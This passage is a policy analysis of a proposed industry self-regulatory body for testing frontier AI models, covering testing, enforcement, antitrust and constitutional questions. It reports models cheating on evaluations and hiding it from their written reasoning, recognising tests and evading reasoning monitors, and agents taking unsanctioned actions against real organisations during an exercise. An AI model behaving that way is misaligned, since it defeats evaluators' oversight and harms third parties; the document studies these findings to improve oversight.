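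A compulsory levy would need an act of Congress. A body that started without a levy would depend on voluntary contributions while developers could still leave. A useful suggestion from CFR for that stage is to put funding and access into the same agreement. Developers would commit to several years of funding and to letting evaluators examine their models, including those they use only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw one commitment while still taking credit for the other.

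## How the body would test models and enforce its rules

To vet a model, the body would have to test it before release, decide whether the results were acceptable and enforce that decision. Hassabis wrote mainly about the tests, and Thomas wrote mainly about what would happen after them. Even together, their plans leave out things a company would need to know before scheduling a launch.

### From notice to testing

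Suppose the tests have become compulsory and a company wants to release a new model on October 31. Under Hassabis's plan, it could hand the model over up to 30 days before release, as early as October 1. A compulsory system would also need a minimum notice period. Otherwise, the company could deliver the model the day before the launch and blame the body for any delay.

Hassabis's proposal would cover the model only if it scored high enough on the body's benchmarks. The company would probably have to run the benchmarks itself, because nobody else would have the model yet. Neither Hassabis nor Thomas specified what the company's notice would have to contain, or how the body would learn of a model that a company didn't report.

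The kind of access examiners get matters as much as when they get it. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Examiners need a version without safeguards to test what a model can do, and the release version to test whether the safeguards work. If a law required only "access", a company could comply by offering only the release version.

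The tests would cover cyber, biological and deception risks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already tests cyber risks by letting models attack simulated company networks. Biological tests cannot safely be that realistic, so examiners have to use substitutes, such as questions for experts or harmless laboratory tasks. A test for deception might give an AI agent a job and an opportunity to break the rules. In September, 25 days after the public got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

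Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the public would trust a body that tested only for the risks that companies and security agencies fear and ignored effects on jobs, privacy and inequality. They may be right, but those effects depend largely on how people use AI, and a month of tests on one model would reveal little about them.

Thirty days would be long by the standards of 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI ran its cyber tests on a pre-release version of the OpenAI model from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model the following week, and AISI published its results on December 1.

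### The missing failing score

The company would need a result by October 31, but no proposal specifies the score at which a model would fail. Hassabis wrote that models would have to pass the body's assessment, and Thomas wrote that they would have to pass a "battery of safety evaluations", but neither defined a pass. Nguyen and colleagues add that the industry has no standards for using test findings to decide how to deploy a model.

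Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how the choice of limit could change which models pass. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol hacking challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges and Sol on 17 percent, while neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra would have failed and Sol would have passed if the regulator failed any model that solved a quarter of the hard challenges, but both would have passed if it failed only models that solved an Elite challenge. The difficulty ratings are also an unreliable basis for a legal limit, since Sol succeeded on only 14 percent of the easy challenges, slightly below its rate on the hard ones.

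Companies' own thresholds do not always prevent them from releasing a model. OpenAI treats its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity as a reason for precautions. A model gets this rating if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections against misuse, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

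The body would have to decide whether to do the same. A limit based only on ability would be simpler and would not depend on safeguards that might fail. But it would deny models above the limit to people who defend computer systems, and it could apply to any model that became good enough at programming. A limit that took safeguards into account would allow more releases, but the body would need a standard for safeguards. It could not require them to stop every jailbreak, because no known safeguard does, as Anthropic argued over Fable 5. It might instead specify how long safeguards must withstand skilled testers.

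### Disputes and appeals

Under Thomas's proposal, a contested finding would go to a process meant to fix the problem rather than punish the company. Formal hearings would be reserved for the rare conflicts the two sides could not settle. The company could appeal the outcome to the body's board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court.

In the example, the company might add a filter and submit the model again, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in about two weeks. Nobody has said whether a second attempt would start another 30 days. Hassabis and Thomas also did not explain what would happen if the body had not finished by October 31. Under OpenAI's plan, the government would do the testing, and the developer could go ahead if the tests were not finished in time.

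Thomas also did not specify whether the model would stay off the market during an appeal. If it did, the model might be outdated by the time the company won in court a year later. Otherwise, the company could release a model that had failed before the appeal was decided. Keeping the model off the market would be more bearable if the supervisor had to decide within a few weeks.

| Step | Hassabis | Thomas | Not specified by either |
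|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Up to 30 days before release | No period given | Minimum period, contents |
| Tests | Cyber, biological and other serious risks, deception | A set of safety evaluations | Number of attempts, computing budget |
| Finding | Model must pass, once tests are compulsory | Model must pass | Failing score |
| Dispute | Not covered | Settlement first, formal hearing if that fails | Deadlines, rules for retesting |
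| Appeal | Not covered | Board, supervisor, federal court | Whether the model can be sold meanwhile |
| After release | Company and body fix critical vulnerabilities | Audits of monitoring, possible suspension | Evidence needed for a suspension |

### How the body would make rules

Thomas expects that an industry body left alone would write too few rules, because its best strategy would be to write one set that satisfied the statute and then stop. He would therefore let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline set in law. If the body did not respond adequately, the supervisor could impose its own rule.

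This combines the powers of two existing supervisors. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the power grid's SRO to propose a standard on a specific matter but, according to Thomas, can do nothing about an inadequate response. The SEC can rewrite its SROs' rules. For example, the AI supervisor could request a rule by March 1 on detecting models that cheat in tests. If the body proposed only that examiners ask the models whether they had cheated, the supervisor could replace the proposal with a better rule.

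The threat is credible only if the supervisor can write a good rule by itself. An understaffed supervisor might prefer a mediocre industry draft to no rule at all, and the industry would know this.

Thomas worries more about a supervisor that interferes for political reasons. He would limit the supervisor's edits to subjects within the body's legal remit, require public comment on its requests and make it give reasons for its decisions. Courts could settle disputes between the supervisor and the body.

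The supervisor would have to approve every new rule, partly because of constitutional limits on private power. This could conflict with Hassabis's plan to update the tests about every three months. If each update counted as a rule and took 240 days to approve, the longest the SEC can take, two more updates would be due before the first took effect. In April, Thomas avoided this problem by letting new benchmarks apply at once, but he did not repeat that exception in July.

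### Audits, penalties and suspension

The body would enforce its rules mostly through audits. Staff who did not help design the tests would check how a company selected its data, trained its models and monitored them after release. They could also question the licensed safety officer who signed off on an evaluation.

The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests for a borderline model or stricter monitoring for a repeat offender. The supervisor would handle major violations and could impose large fines or suspend a model already in use, which Thomas had left to the SRO in April. But the body would keep the power to block a model's release until it passed testing, which may matter more. For a company with a launch planned, a failed test has much the same effect as a suspension.

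Thomas argues that an industry body would use its powers because each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one company will want it enforced against its rivals. The law would also require the body to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could punish it for failing to do so or act against a developer directly. These legal duties are probably a more reliable incentive than rivalry, because developers have little reason to seek enforcement of a rule they all dislike, and they might all dislike having to wait a month before each launch.

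### Models used only inside a company

Thomas would require a model to pass the tests even if only its developer's staff used it. Hassabis's reviews would take place before release, so a company could use an untested model internally for as long as it liked.

Thomas's wider rule makes sense because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Someone could steal it, or it could misuse its access to the company's computers. AISI saw this kind of danger during a routine cyber exercise in its research environment, when AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had given them internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do. The exercise involved seven models and 122 runs.

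The body would face the same danger, because it would test new models with their safeguards off. AISI later made its test environment more secure, and the models had no internet access in its November tests. Such isolation reduces the risk of accidents but also makes a test less like a real attack.

Internal use is also harder to regulate than a launch. Developers try out early versions of a model while they are still training it, and Thomas did not define when this becomes deployment. A 30-day review of each version would slow research considerably. Without a public announcement to alert it, the body would also have to rely on audits and on safety officers willing to report their employers. As a compromise, the body could require a review only when a model gains broad access to the company's systems.

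### What a cyber test can establish

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is among the best recent evidence of what pre-release tests can do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI did not plant a weak route for the models to find, as it had in earlier exercises.

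The models tried to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000, a small expense next to five months of building.

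These results are strong evidence that both models can break into a hardened network without human help, but weaker evidence about what a customer could do to a real company, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and no security team was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

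Sol's failure is harder to interpret than the other models' success. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts, and called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Chance could also explain the failure, since a model that can break in one time out of five will still fail 12 independent runs in a row about 7 percent of the time. Someone with $168 to spend on each attempt can keep trying. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a licensing test, because the test would approve the models that failed to do anything dangerous.

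Tests also become obsolete quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older AISI exercise, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, but AISI reported that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer than it did. If every new frontier model can beat a test, the test no longer helps examiners tell them apart. To replace a test of this quality every three months, the body would need at least two teams working at the same time if each test took five months to build.

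Nguyen and colleagues conclude that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. They add that test results often lack uncertainty estimates, and that a one-time certificate poorly suits a system that changes after the test. A developer could pass in October and update the model in November, and neither Hassabis nor Thomas specified how large a change would require a new review.

### Models that cheat or recognize a test

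In July, AISI examined whether models followed the rules of its cyber tests. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope shortcut to a goal. AISI used another AI model to review the full record of each run. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI considers its figures a minimum because the reviewing model may have missed some attempts.

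Successful cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so a model that cheats on a test for dangerous abilities would probably fail when it should have passed. That is safer than wrongly passing a dangerous model, but it would give developers good grounds to dispute the result. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organization. Examiners can check the records by hand, as AISI does before it publishes results, but this takes time. AISI warned that pressure to move fast could make proper checks difficult, and a fixed 30-day limit would add to that pressure.

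When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Hassabis wanted models to reason in text that people can read, but AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Readable reasoning is still worth having because it sometimes shows what a model was trying to do, but a transcript with no sign of cheating doesn't prove that the model behaved well.

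A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test is a greater problem for the body, since it could pass when it should fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These results weaken the evidence that the model would behave equally well outside tests, though they don't prove that it would behave worse. OpenAI had already conceded, in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

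Tests of ability are less vulnerable to this problem than tests of deception. GPT-6.2 Astra needed skill to break into Zero Energy 12 times, whether or not it knew the network was fake. But a model that recognized a test could hide a skill, and could certainly hide an inclination to deceive.

### Secret tests, training records and monitoring

To address unreliable scores, Hassabis proposes held-out tests, which developers cannot train their models on. Zero Energy met this condition because AISI had never used it before. But a model can still detect that a secret test is a test, and secrecy alone does not keep a test difficult for long.

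The audits Thomas proposed would also cover training, so they could reveal things that no final test would. Auditors could check whether a developer had used test questions as training data, or had rewarded a model for reaching its goal by any means. AISI's findings support this approach. It found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods substantially shape this behavior. But the body would need a legal right to see developers' records. Even AISI, which has close relations with developers, did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and had to leave both out of part of its study.

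Monitoring after release would catch some of what the tests missed. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities, and under Thomas's, the supervisor could suspend a model that turned out to be dangerous. The body could also approve a model on conditions. According to Thesis9, OpenAI already does something similar on its own. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk cybersecurity help and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whose activity it continues to monitor. Such a condition would let defenders use the model while the body learned more about how it behaved outside tests. But it would work only while the developer ran the model on computers it controlled and could still restrict or withdraw it.

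## What the president could do without Congress

Most of the powers that Hassabis and Thomas wanted for the new body would require an act of Congress. A president can tell federal agencies how to use the authority Congress has given them but cannot create new authority over private companies. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), when it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike.

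The June 2 order stayed within that limit. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order told the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to issue directives that bind other agencies. It gave developers only a voluntary framework. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* adds that the order's enforcement section created no new criminal authority.

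An order for a FINRA-like body could have gone a little further by telling CAISI to cooperate with a private testing organization and treat its results as reliable. But the developers would have had to found the organization themselves, because federal law bars agencies from creating corporations to act for them unless Congress specifically authorizes it.

### Why the SEC's powers do not reach AI models

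The SEC's power to register associations of brokers and dealers does not extend to AI developers. The Exchange Act defines brokers and dealers by their trade in securities, and the SEC cannot change those definitions.

If a developer sold shares to the public, it would have to disclose more, but the SEC still could not order tests of its models or keep a model that failed them off the market. The developer would have to publish annual and quarterly reports, describe the main risks to its business, and disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it was material to investors. The SEC could sue the company for fraud if it told investors that all its models had passed outside tests when one had failed, but the fraud rule already covers private sales of shares.

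Stock exchanges offer a less direct route. They are also SROs and set conditions for the companies they list, so an exchange could in theory require listed AI developers to submit to testing. Such a rule would probably fail in court. In *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC* (2024), a federal appeals court struck down Nasdaq's rules on disclosing board diversity because they had too little to do with the purposes of the Exchange Act. Testing whether AI models can help with biological weapons has even less to do with those purposes.

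### The Defense Production Act

Thomas accepts that the full plan needs a statute, but he argues that the president could start without one. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. They would form a "proto-SRO" with protection from antitrust liability, write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval.

The Act contains several very different powers. According to the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, Title I lets the president put certain contracts ahead of all others, while Title VII allows voluntary agreements that antitrust law would normally forbid. Title I can compel a company. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that the Pentagon threatened in February to invoke the Act to use Anthropic's software without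 its consent. President Biden had earlier used the Act, in an order since rescinded, to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. Lawfare points out that the main compulsory powers were meant for steel mills and tank factories and are an awkward fit for a dispute about AI safeguards. They would be no better suited to requiring companies to join a standards body.

Thomas's plan relies on the voluntary part, section 708. The president, or an agency acting for him, must first find conditions that may pose a direct threat to the national defense. The agency then works out an agreement with the companies. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. An agreement can last up to five years.

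Companies that take part get a defense against federal and state antitrust lawsuits. It covers only what they do to develop or carry out the agreement, and a company that breaks the terms loses the defense. In April, the Department of Justice (2026) approved an updated agreement of this kind for a nuclear fuel consortium that the Energy Department sponsors. It also reviewed the consortium's plans of action, the documents that put the agreement into practice. If every new set of AI tests needed its own plan of action, Hassabis's three-month updates would require frequent Justice Department reviews.

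Cyber tests would fit section 708 well, because the Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defense. Tests for deception would be harder to justify. A slowdown would be harder still, since the Act exists mainly to help industry produce more.

Congress had last extended the Act through September 2026, according to Lawfare, but the Act's expiry clause has long exempted section 708. A bigger problem for Thomas's idea than the deadline is that a voluntary agreement binds only those who sign it, so a developer could stay out and release its models as before.

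### Federal contracts and export controls

Thomas would add some pressure by having the government buy AI only from companies that met the body's standards, once CAISI had approved those standards. This could influence every developer that wants federal business, and a contractor that broke the terms could lose the contract. The requirement would not apply to a model sold only to private customers.

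Federal contracts are small relative to the largest developers' revenue. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, while the company's run-rate revenue had reached $14 billion by the following February. Anthropic risked that business in its dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Purchasing conditions must also be reasonably related to what the government is buying. Federal courts blocked President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors partly because they thought it exceeded his purchasing powers. Requiring tests of the model an agency is buying would be easier to defend than requiring tests of every model the seller makes.

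Export controls are the harshest available tool, as Anthropic learned in June. They can apply to a developer that has signed no agreement, and Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from most of the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court. But the controls regulate foreigners' access, and they give the Commerce Department no general power to make a company join an organization or pass a safety test before serving Americans. It is also disputed whether they cover AI that people use over the internet.

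| Tool | Whom it reaches | What it can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order alone | Federal agencies | Cooperation with a private body | Cannot bind developers |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Companies that sign | Nothing, though companies that break the terms lose their antitrust defense | Developers can stay out |
| Purchasing conditions | Companies that sell to the government | Testing, as a term of the contract | No hold on private sales |
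| Export controls | Developers whose models foreigners use | A license before foreigners get access | Doubtful legal basis for online AI |

### What only Congress can supply

Even together, these tools would not make membership compulsory. Congress would have to do that, as it did for brokers, and would also have to authorize the levy Thomas wants to use to fund the body.

Without a new law, a private body could still have some means of holding developers to its rules. Developers could sign contracts promising to obey it, and the FTC can already sue a company that deceives customers by breaking a public promise. But a developer could refuse to sign or leave when its contract allowed, and no contract between companies would give the body the legal powers of FINRA, whose members can lose their right to trade with the public.

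An arrangement without a statute might not last. A new president can revoke an executive order on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Thomas argues that developers who joined early would gain an advantage by shaping norms that would probably survive into a formal system. This gives developers a reason to join only if they expect Congress to act eventually.

Only Congress can also grant a lasting exemption from antitrust law. This may be the most urgent need, because the companies could get into legal trouble before the body tests any models.

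### Why rivals' safety agreements are risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including most deals between rivals to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se" and hear no defense that they were reasonable. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with the benefits to competition.

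An agreement to share news of a jailbreak would come under the rule of reason and would probably be safe. An agreement to slow down would be much riskier for the companies. If five developers agree that none of them will release a new model before March, their customers lose the competition that would have given them better models sooner, and the agreement looks a lot like a limit on output.

A safety rationale may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was too dangerous. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes models unsafe.

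A body that sets and applies standards falls somewhere in between. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards, but established firms can abuse standards. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an employee of a leading manufacturer used his position on a safety committee to help brand a rival's boiler device as unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable. An AI body could face the same accusation if it failed a startup's model on the advice of an engineer on loan from a competitor.

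FINRA has protection from antitrust law that the AI body would lack. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court decided that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of them. An AI body created by executive order could not make the same argument, because Congress would not have put any agency in charge of what it does.

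People disagree about how much antitrust risk deters useful work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that it may discourage cooperation even when the benefits are demonstrable. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees in its *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. It cites experts who thought that even Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic shared Mythos with other companies for defensive work, risked violating Section 1. That seems doubtful, although some of those companies do compete with Anthropic. But the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, maintains that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Both sides can be right, because joint testing is much easier to defend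 than an agreement to slow down.

### Amodei's waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

In his September 12 essay calling for slower development, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. He wrote that the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not need to take part. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

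Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they argue the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of a subscription. The complaint relies mainly on public statements from September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei's proposals within hours.

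The plaintiffs objected to a private agreement among the companies to slow down, which they called a "shortcut" (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They did not object to a company slowing down on its own, and they accepted that the companies could ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption, which is sensible because the law generally protects joint lobbying.

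Proving that agreement will probably be the hardest part. Executives can praise the same essay without promising each other anything, and courts require more than similar behavior. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". But the employees were asking the government to support a global effort, so the statement looks more like lobbying than a secret deal. The case would be stronger if the companies had set a common date or a limit on training.

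Even a weak case can make companies cautious, because a successful antitrust plaintiff recovers three times the damage. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the damage would be $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million.

The lawsuit also shows that the waiver would not fully protect the companies. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but that promise would not bind subscribers or state attorneys general. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act is the only tool available to the president that would give the companies a defense against such plaintiffs, and it would not cover statements the companies made before the agreement process began.

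### Exemption or guidance

The administration showed little enthusiasm for a waiver. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's later article, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. This skepticism is a problem for Thomas's plan, because the attorney general would have to approve a voluntary agreement after consulting Ferguson.

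Critics outside the government were suspicious too. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" but thought safety talks could go ahead under a different structure.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate releases. Most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies should weigh lost competition against safety at all. At least one was open to an exemption,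 fearing a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated without one.

According to one answer, a standard-setting organization might deal with the safety concerns under existing law. That is plausible if the organization publishes tests and lets each developer decide what to do with the results, but less plausible if it blocks releases or coordinates a slowdown, which are the powers that would make the FINRA-like body a regulator.

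The experts' preferred solution, a letter from the Justice Department, would show a court what the government thinks, but it would not have stopped the September lawsuit. The agencies were also slow to issue new guidance. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, they withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained. They opened an inquiry into new guidelines on February 23, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), and were still revising them in July.

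### State laws

Three states have their own laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic, which supported the law, notes that it spares companies with annual revenue below $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same revenue threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

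These laws rely on disclosure and audits, so they would not do the new body's main job of testing models before release. An executive order could not cancel them either. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 and signed an order the next month telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Each law remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

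A developer that joined a body created by executive order would still have to report the same incident to California and New York on different deadlines. The body and the states could share some work. For example, Illinois might accept the body's audit as one of its annual audits if it considered an organization with developers on its board independent.

### The federal bills

Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would override state laws for three years. Its licensed auditors would not form a self-regulatory organization (SRO). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would also require incident reports and protect whistleblowers, much as the states do. If Congress had passed it at the end of 2026, the three years would have included the first two years of Illinois's audits, assuming the override applied to them.

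In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. His criticism is reasonable, since states would lose their powers immediately, while CAISI was still finding and licensing auditors. Delaying the override until the auditors were working would solve much of that problem.

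Other proposals covered smaller parts of the plan. An amendment to the defense bill posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would exempt some cooperation on AI from antitrust law but still allow action against companies that acted in bad faith. Negotiators in the Senate had secured a narrow exemption in the same annual bill earlier in the year. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) wrote in September that they had "sought" it, which suggests that it had not survived. In *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Representative Warren Davidson (2026) proposed using the defense bill to modernize the Defense Production Act.

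| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | License auditors, override state laws for three years | Discussion draft of June 4, not formally introduced as of June 5 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | Impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models | Text unpublished as of September 14 |
| Senate antitrust exemption | Exempt AI companies narrowly | Secured earlier in 2026, apparently dropped by September |
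| House antitrust amendment | Exempt some AI cooperation | Filed in June |
| Davidson's amendment | Modernize the Defense Production Act | Filed in June |

None of the five would create a FINRA-like body. Overriding state laws is probably the best bargaining chip for anyone who wants Congress to create one, because developers might accept compulsory membership in exchange for a single set of rules. Such a deal would need votes from both parties. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom considers a bipartisan compromise necessary for any override, but the title of his article, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), implies that it might not be enough.

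## The constitutional objection

Congress could give an AI regulator powers that a president cannot, but only if the Constitution allows that kind of regulator. Some lawyers think the Constitution does not allow a private body to have FINRA's powers. Their argument applies equally to FINRA itself and to an AI regulator modeled on it.

### Morgan's case against FINRA

Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets, made the argument in a two-page paper on August 6, *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026). In outline, he reasons as follows:

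1. The Constitution gives executive power, the power to carry out and enforce federal law, to the president.
2. The president can share that power only with officers who hold a proper appointment under the Appointments Clause. The Senate must confirm senior officers. Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers without the Senate.
3. FINRA uses executive power when it examines brokers and enforces the securities laws.
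4. Nobody at FINRA holds such an appointment.
5. FINRA is therefore unconstitutional, and a FINRA for AI would be too.

Morgan had defended the claim about executive power more fully in a July brief that the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, in which a broker whom FINRA disciplined is appealing to the D.C. Circuit. Morgan points out that Congress requires FINRA to apply federal law as well as its own rules, and that FINRA can end a broker's career. Its hearing officers do nearly the same job as the SEC's administrative law judges, and the Supreme Court decided in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) that those judges are officers who need a proper appointment.

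He also warns that Congress could replace the FTC with a nonprofit "Federal Trade Corporation" that would license every business trading across state lines and could cancel the license of any that disobeyed. If a defendant claimed the right not to testify, the corporation could reply that it was not the government. Congress is unlikely to do this to the whole economy, but a private body that decided which AI models Americans could buy would be a smaller version of this corporation.

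The D.C. Circuit had not scheduled a hearing when the foundation filed its brief. A similar challenge had reached the Sixth Circuit, where the New Civil Liberties Alliance also argued, in *Smith v. SEC and FINRA Petitioners Opening Brief* (2025), that FINRA's enforcement action violated the right to a jury trial.

Morgan's conclusion that "there can't be a FINRA for AI" is too broad, because a body that only tests models for willing companies uses no executive power. His argument against a compulsory body is more serious, but it works only if such a body counts as part of the government.

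### When a private body counts as government

The Supreme Court's test comes from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a free-speech case against Amtrak. A corporation is part of the government if the government created it by a special law, did so for governmental purposes, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Amtrak met all three conditions, even though Congress had declared it was not a government agency.

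On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit applied this test to another private regulator in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a nonprofit that writes and enforces national rules for thoroughbred racing under the FTC's supervision. The court found that it was private because its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the racing law, and because the government appoints none of its directors. The Appointments Clause therefore did not apply to those directors.

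FINRA would probably count as private too, since it is a Delaware nonprofit and the government does not appoint its governors. Morgan quotes *Lebron* for the principle that government cannot escape the Constitution "by simply resorting to the corporate form", but he does not apply the case's three conditions, which is the biggest gap in his argument.

Morgan has some support. In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the Appointments Clause covers anyone with significant and continuing federal authority, whether or not the government employs them. On December 3, Berry (2026) argued in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the directors of such entities need the same appointment as federal officers. But the Fifth Circuit said that only the Supreme Court could adopt the Office's view in place of *Lebron*, so Morgan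 is in effect asking for a change in the law.

The *Lebron* test also affects how to set up an AI body. If Congress created it and the supervisor appointed most of its board, a court would probably treat it as part of the government. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board counts as part of the government because the SEC appoints its members, even though its founding statute calls it private. If developers incorporated the body themselves and the board chose its own independent members, it would probably remain private, but it would then have to satisfy another constitutional rule.

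### The private nondelegation doctrine

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how much government power Congress can give to private bodies. As the Fifth Circuit explains it, a private body may use such power only while it stays subordinate to an agency that oversees its work. The private body can do much of the work, but the agency must control the decisions.

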